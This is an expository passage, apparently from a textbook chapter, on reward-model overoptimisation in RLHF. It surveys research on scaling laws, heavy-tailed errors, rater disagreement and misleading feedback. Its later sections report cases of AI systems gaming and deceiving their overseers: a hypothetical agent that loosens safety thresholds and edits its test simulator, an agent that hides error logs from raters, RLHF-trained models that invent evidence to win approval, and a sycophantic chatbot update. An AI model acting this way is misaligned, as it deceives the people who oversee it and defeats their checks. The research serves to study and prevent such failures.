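### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Tracing these curves for a real language model would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model. They generated 100,000 pairs of outputs and labelled the output that the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons.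 They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gain over the starting policy closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how quickly the gold score rises, and b sets how quickly that rise slows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gain of a²/(4b), so halving b would double the maximum gain and quadruple the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) with a gain of b·d. This curve is probably inaccurate very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

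Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. Predicting new results is much better evidence for the curve than fitting data they had already seen.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was nearly the same for every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost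 the same KL divergence.

#### KL as a measure of optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy produced by the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes may be unrelated to reward and add divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

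*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that adding a KL penalty to the reward let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but didn't improve the gold score, which depended only on the divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, since it halted the policy at a point on the same gold-score curve that an unpenalised run would have passed through. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers couldn't explain why. They warn that the penalty result could be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful for choosing where to stop, but it doesn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

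#### Two kinds of error

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using a standard classification of its causes.

The mildest cause is independent noise. If a score is the true reward plus noise, and both follow bell curves, then the share of any gain in score that is real is

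Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the score. Noise of this kind can therefore explain why the true reward improves less than the score suggests, but not why it would fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far too long to be useful, as they had seen in other experiments. D is a case of this type, because it is rare in the reference model's output and the proxy's error on it is large enough to put it at the top. They didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they caution that the curves might not hold for models that are.

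### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

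Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest, so repeated training on the same data can't have caused the decline. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so these data give no reason to prefer either of Gao's curves.

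IPO declined less than the other two methods, and little or not at all with the largest model. In smaller models, an output's length predicted its implicit reward more closely, but penalising length didn't remove the decline. For a given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had no clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer watching that accuracy wouldn't notice the policy getting worse.

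Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss, which leaves the policy underconstrained. In the earlier example, a policy that gave D 99% of the time still minimised the loss. As training pushes apart the probabilities of the outputs in the data, probability can therefore shift towards outputs that nobody compared.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects their curves. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes such a rule, using a model that treats RLHF as picking a winner from a pool of candidates.

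The pool contains every possible response. Each has a true reward R drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks a suitable response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. A trained policy can use the comparisons but can move at most K nats from the reference policy. However it does so, its average gain is at most

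σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The minimum comes from two separate limits.

1. **The KL budget.** The Bayesian account showed that no policy's penalised objective can exceed β log Z. With β = 1 and t(R − μ) as the reward, for any positive t, this gives t · gain − K ≤ log E[exp(t(R − μ))]. The average on the right is over the reference policy's choices, which follow the original bell curve, so the right-hand side is t²σ²/2. Rearranging gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
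2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, which here stands for the largest R − μ among the suitable compared responses, or 0 if none is positive. The average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2), because a maximum is no larger than a sum. Taking logarithms and minimising over t as before gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

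Suppose M is 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.01. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the gain is at most 4.17σ, and a KL budget above 8.7 nats can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.69σ. If the budget is 2 nats, the gain is at most 2σ, and more comparisons won't raise that limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and rank them by comparing every pair. The policy then uses best-of-n, drawing about e^K of the suitable responses at random and returning the highest-ranked. When K and p√M are large, the gain is at least about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). For very large M, this formula and the bound differ by a factor of at most √2, but in the example above they give 2.02σ and 4.17σ, which differ by a factor of about two.

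This construction scores each response by its average true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected true reward equals its expected score. Further optimisation of the score may stop raising the expected true reward, but it can't lower it. The expected true reward can decline only if the learned scores differ from those averages, and the theorem doesn't cover how that happens.

#### The experiments

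Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

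These peaks followed a straight line in √log M. With noise-free labels, the line explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variance (R²) across the three proxy sizes, for both best-of-n and tilting. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M explained 57%. When the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model instead, which reversed about a third of them, the line in √log M explained slightly less, 94.7% to 96.3%.

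The results strongly support diminishing returns to data. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because a line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well with noise-free labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. Over this range of M, √log M differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. With noise-free labels, the larger proxies did favour the square root by a statistically significant margin. The fitted line also leaves out p, so a developer can't yet use the formula to set a KL budget.

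The model assumes that rewards are independent, so knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict the reward of a paraphrase. Real reward models are useful because they generalise between similar outputs. The independence model also fixes the comparisons in advance, which rules out collecting new ones as the policy changes. The bell curve is only an approximation, because the gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. In their experiments, they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and they took preferences from a reward model. They list policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

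### Extreme scores

The bell curve matters because it makes extreme scores very rare. With heavier tails, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean score within any KL limit, as noted in the earlier comparison with best-of-n. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can then fail to protect the true reward at all.

Suppose the chance that an output from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³. Then only one output in a billion scores above 1,000, and those outputs average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. This second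 policy is almost identical to the reference model, so its true reward is almost the same unless its rare outputs are enormously valuable. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the first policy's divergence would be about 10 nats.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think this failure is more likely when developers hold KL at a fixed value, because once the score is high, the policy can raise it further by making its rare outputs more extreme while the quality of its other outputs declines.

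If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires independence, and an error that averages zero isn't enough. In one example, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs scoring above 6, those from this range outnumber those with true rewards above 6 by more than a million to one, so a search for high scores finds outputs with true rewards of at most 1.

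To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence found 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the original policy and raise its average score by less than 0.03, so this would be a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

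These tests suggest that heavy tails don't explain the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and true reward, because outputs that the proxy badly overrates tend to have features that people dislike. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

#### A penalty for extreme ratios

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a few outputs with huge ratios count for much more. It is about 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two policies above, so the more extreme policy now gets a larger penalty instead of a smaller one. The best policy under this penalty has the same straight-line form as the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. Zhang and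 colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can rise, even with heavy tails, but this doesn't guarantee a good true reward.

One experiment raised a proxy reward model's scores to powers as high as the tenth while keeping their sign, which preserves the ranking but makes the tails heavy. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on these scores, and a stronger reward model supplied the gold score. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

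In a second experiment, the policy's own behaviour produced the heavy tails. The policy could send arbitrary tokens to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which gave some nonsensical sequences very high scores. With the KL penalty, a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell, but with the Rényi penalty it approached a plateau. Every run used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL, so some of the added stability may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

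### When most outcomes are bad

In the models so far, overoptimisation at most wastes effort or makes answers worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when it would be disastrous. The paper considers a highly capable agent that understands its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

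Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to do so, and most such arrangements would be terrible for people. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

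Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified version, each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability q, independently of everything else, and the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If the agent is to end up with a safe outcome with probability at least v, the proxy needs at least

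(1/q) · KL(v ‖ s) bits,

where KL(v ‖ s) is the divergence, measured in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability s.

The proof divides the outcomes into 1/q groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the top-scoring outcome in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, and each placement requires information. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should be safe half the time, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A human comparison provides at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 4 million of them, 13 times as many as in the largest dataset in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues.

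If every outcome were attainable, 4 bits would be enough, so nearly all of the requirement comes from not knowing what the agent will be able to do. A chatbot can write any text, so the result is less relevant to single answers than to agents acting in the world. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the result with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks once they were known, but there are too many to list in advance.

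The bound covers information from any source, including the text used to pretrain the reward model, which contains a great deal about what people value. It also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that share the same reward. They argue that the requirement can stay just as large, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. If attainability varied independently within a cell, a large cell would almost always contain an attainable outcome, and the factor of 1/q would nearly disappear.

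They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy that, when optimised by a limited amount, gives a better policy than an uninformed one. They limit optimisation with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. The best-of-4 row in the opening table is a small example, since it beats both no search and a longer search. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimisation, so developers still need some way to measure the true reward.

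### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to measure the true reward on a sample of outputs during training and stop when that reward peaks. This avoids the decline but doesn't raise the peak. Other methods try to raise it, either by correcting the reward model or by making the search less sensitive to the reward model's errors.

#### Fresh labels where the errors are

Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit but didn't test their prediction. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that the total distance d is split equally among k rounds. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single round by b·d·log k. Going from one round to four would add 1.39·b·d, and going from four to sixteen would add the same amount again but require four times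 as many rounds of labelling.

Envelope sampling is meant to find the reward model's errors before the main training run. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cheap judge, such as a language model that grades outputs, and a small budget for expert labels. Developers commonly label ordinary outputs from the current model, use the labels to correct the judge, and then optimise against it. But a judge that is right about nearly all ordinary outputs can still be badly wrong about a few rare ones, and optimisation will make those rare outputs common.

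They prove that the corrected judge costs the policy at most

C · Var(error) / (2β)

in the penalised objective J, where Var(error) is the variance of the remaining error on the distribution that supplied the labelled outputs. C is the largest factor by which optimisation could make an output more common than it is in that distribution. If the labels come from the reference model in the four-output example and the judge still overrates D, C is at least 13 at β = 0.5, because D's probability rises from 5% to 65%.

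To keep C small, they take a range of plausible rewards around the judge, find the highest probability each output could have after optimisation for any of them, and rescale these values into a distribution, the envelope. In practice, they sample from a model optimised against the uncorrected judge and keep its less likely outputs more often. They then compared labels from the envelope with labels from the starting model in two experiments:

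| Result | Before optimisation | Labels from starting model | Labels from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality of clinical notes (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Wrong answers to users with a mistaken belief | 3.1% | above 33% | 2.1% |

In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so optimisation led the model to invent vital signs. Eight labelled notes were enough to correct the judge's instructions if the notes came from the envelope. In the second experiment, the judge favoured answers that agreed with users who held a wrong belief. The figures for this experiment are for 256 labels. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

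The envelope did much more to prevent harm than to improve the notes, which were barely better than the untrained model's. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the judge's, which developers usually can't verify. In the clinical experiment, another language model stood in for the physicians. In the other experiment, the model chose between only two answers to each question, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy exactly instead of training one.

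#### Pessimism and ensembles

Some pessimistic methods lower an output's score when the estimate is uncertain. An ensemble of reward models can do this by treating disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. Other pessimistic methods, such as that of Huang and colleagues, limit how much a high score can count.

Suppose a second reward model in the four-output example gives A, B and C the same scores as the first but scores D at −1. Taking the lower of the two scores for each output puts D last and raises the mean true reward of best-of-16 from 0.29 to 1.93. If the second model also scores D at 3, taking the lower score changes nothing. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward-model ensembles reduced but didn't eliminate reward hacking.

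In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine the scores of several language models and reward models in a weighted sum, choosing the weights with a small set of outputs whose true rewards are known. A model with misleading scores can get a near-zero or negative weight. They report that, on visual questions and mathematics, this made selection among samples more robust to reward hacking without losing performance.

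Their analysis also shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. They consider questions with two possible answers and m equally good models, where each model's score for the right answer over the wrong one has mean 1 and standard deviation s, and any two models' errors have correlation η. Choosing the answer with the higher combined score is right with probability

Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With s = 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Ten models with independent errors are right 94% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they reach only 75%, and no number of extra models can take them past 76%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, especially those that come from the raters.

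## What is left out: the people who give the feedback

Every description so far starts from a score r(x, y) for each output. Developers fit that score to the choices of many people, who often disagree, sometimes miss errors and may favour an answer because it pleases them. The fit reduces these choices to one number per output, and the policy learns only from that number.

### How often raters disagree

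Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of outputs. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and in 39% of the pairs they disagreed about which output was better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and they disagreed in 24%. These counts leave out pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

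Most of the disagreement came from taste or from vague prompts. In samples that the researchers read closely, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the outputs contributed to 14% and 24%. Raters could prefer either of two answers without making a mistake when, for example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

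The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish differences in raters' tastes from noise in their choices. If 73% of raters choose the first of two outputs, the fitted model gives it a reward about 1 higher than the second. The difference is the same whether all the raters find the outputs nearly equal, or 73% strongly prefer the first and 27% strongly prefer the second. Developers also commonly keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which removes the split from the data.

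A reward model can score one output well above another even when people disagree strongly about which is better. Zhang and colleagues combined the raters' five-point scores in HelpSteer2 and trained a reward model to predict the result. The model's scores for two outputs differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the average for agreement than for a tie.

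People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated similar answers to similar prompts. In PRISM, the 75-country dataset, the median rater's scores were at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. Small differences between the prompts could justify some of the gaps, but a few careless raters are unlikely to explain inconsistency this common.

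### Circular preferences

Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's choices, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a headache, and three raters rank a short answer, a detailed one and a cautious one that mainly advises seeing a doctor:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
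| 3 | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the short one. No score can match all three majorities, because the short answer would have to score higher than itself. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers the majority's choice in each pair, when the true figure is 67%. More votes from the same raters wouldn't improve the fit.

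A group's majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. If three raters rank three answers at random, a cycle appears one time in 18. But the paper also proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings are random enough, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. A language model can give a vast number of answers, so some cycles are almost inevitable under that assumption. Real rankings are less random, because nearly everyone ranks gibberish last. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if a majority prefers some other answer to each of them.

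### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count here is its average chance of winning against the other outputs.

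This ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose three of five raters rank the headache answers, from best to worst, as short, detailed, cautious, and the other two rank them detailed, cautious, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The detailed answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the cautious one every time, so its average is 70%. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts the detailed answer first, with scores of 1.55 for detailed, 1.24 for short and 0 for cautious. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer the detailed answer to the short one, but only 40% do.

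If the developers had never included the cautious answer, the short one would have come first. The order of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs people compared, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

Comparisons also omit how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning them is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of users choose the answer without them, so the fit scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the low-income students gained only 0.1 units, mentioning the grants would make users worse off on average, but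 they would make the same choices.

No method of analysing the comparisons can avoid this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when hidden context matters, even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to tell which output has the higher average value. The standard fit does rank outputs by their average value when hidden context acts like random noise that is spread the same way for every output. Income doesn't act this way in the Pell Grant example, because it matters much more for one answer than for the other.

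Because the fit works like an election, raters can also gain by voting strategically. In the five-rater example, the three who like the short answer best could falsely rank the detailed answer last. That would cut its average from 70% to 40% and put the short answer first.

### Replacing the score with a game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, respond to circular preferences by dropping the single score. They train a preference model that reads two outputs together and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They then look for the policy

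π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an output from π beats an output from π′. This is the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. It is a Nash equilibrium, a point in a game where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In the circular example, a policy that always gave the short answer would lose 67% of comparisons to one that always gave the cautious answer. No answer wins more than half of its comparisons against a policy that gives each answer a third of the time. The short answer, for example, ties with itself, wins 67% of comparisons with the detailed answer and wins 33% with the cautious one, which averages to 50%. The other two answers also average 50%.

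In practice, the program draws one output from the current policy and another from a rival, such as a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The preference model estimates the probability that the first output is preferred, and this estimate is used as the reward in an ordinary policy-gradient update. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simple version where the policy plays against itself may be unstable, and added a stabilising step before applying the method to language models.

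Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. In their example, three kinds of people, making up 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the population, have circular preferences. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher than the others, so pure reward maximisation always gives that answer. The Nash policy gives the three answers 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time. The example overstates the difference from standard RLHF, where the KL penalty would keep the policy close to the reference model when the scores are almost equal.

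The game still relies on pooled choices. In the Pell Grant example, the answer without the grants wins 80% of comparisons, so at the equilibrium without a penalty, the model never mentions the grants. The "randomly chosen person" is also drawn from the people the developers recruited, and the preference model learns their mistakes along with their tastes.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit each method can lose. They assume that each user's benefit from an output lies between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number k sets how closely choices follow benefits. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the trained policy's average benefit.

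If each user gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 at k = 5. Some population therefore exists for which any method gets at most about 40% of the possible benefit. For large k, Nash learning comes close to this limit. RLHF's distortion is about twice as large or worse without a limit on KL divergence, and with such a limit it can grow exponentially in k. These are worst cases, so they don't show that users of an ordinary chatbot lose this much. They do show that the equilibrium is a safer way to combine conflicting choices, and that some of the loss comes from the comparisons themselves.

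### Raters who see only part of what happened

We have assumed so far that raters know what they are choosing between. But an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and return a short report, and a rater who reads only the report has to guess what else the agent did.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. If developers treat these choices as judgements of what really happened, RLHF learns a reward for how good the work looks.

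Their example is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The log is empty if the agent hides the errors from a failure or doesn't try to install the software. The rater believes that 10% of empty logs come from hidden failures, and so values an empty log at −0.6 on average.

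| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Honesty would look better to the rater only if the rater believed that at least 83% of empty logs conceal a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, where a policy does worse work but the rater underestimates it less. For example, a PhD student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that is optimal for RLHF but not for the true reward shows at least one of these faults, compared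 with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would pass over. The result doesn't require any intention to deceive, and it also applies to DPO.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can lead a model to mislead real people. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the output people approved was correct.

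The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. To judge the answers, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes for each one, with the passage in front of them. To judge the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each one. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

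| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose after RLHF, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators seemed to try as hard as before, since they still used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program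 from the model before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Later work casts serious doubt on how typical this is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that around 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward-model experiment with full passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

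They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say such cuts are common in widely used training software. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

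Given that reply, the experiment tests Lang's theory better than it tests ordinary RLHF. A judge who can't check an answer rewards persuasion, and the persuasion then worked even on people who had the passage but little time. The rerun suggests that a model with enough information, trained with a judge that also has it, can get more reward by answering correctly. Neither experiment shows how often developers' raters can't check the answers they judge.

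### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually judge someone else's conversation, while a user who presses a thumbs-up button judges a reply to their own question, often about their own ideas or decisions. The reply can change how the user feels before they judge it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

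OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the positive user data. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the model on 28 April. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

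This is strong evidence that user approval can diverge from what a developer wants, because users' approval was part of the reason for the release. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

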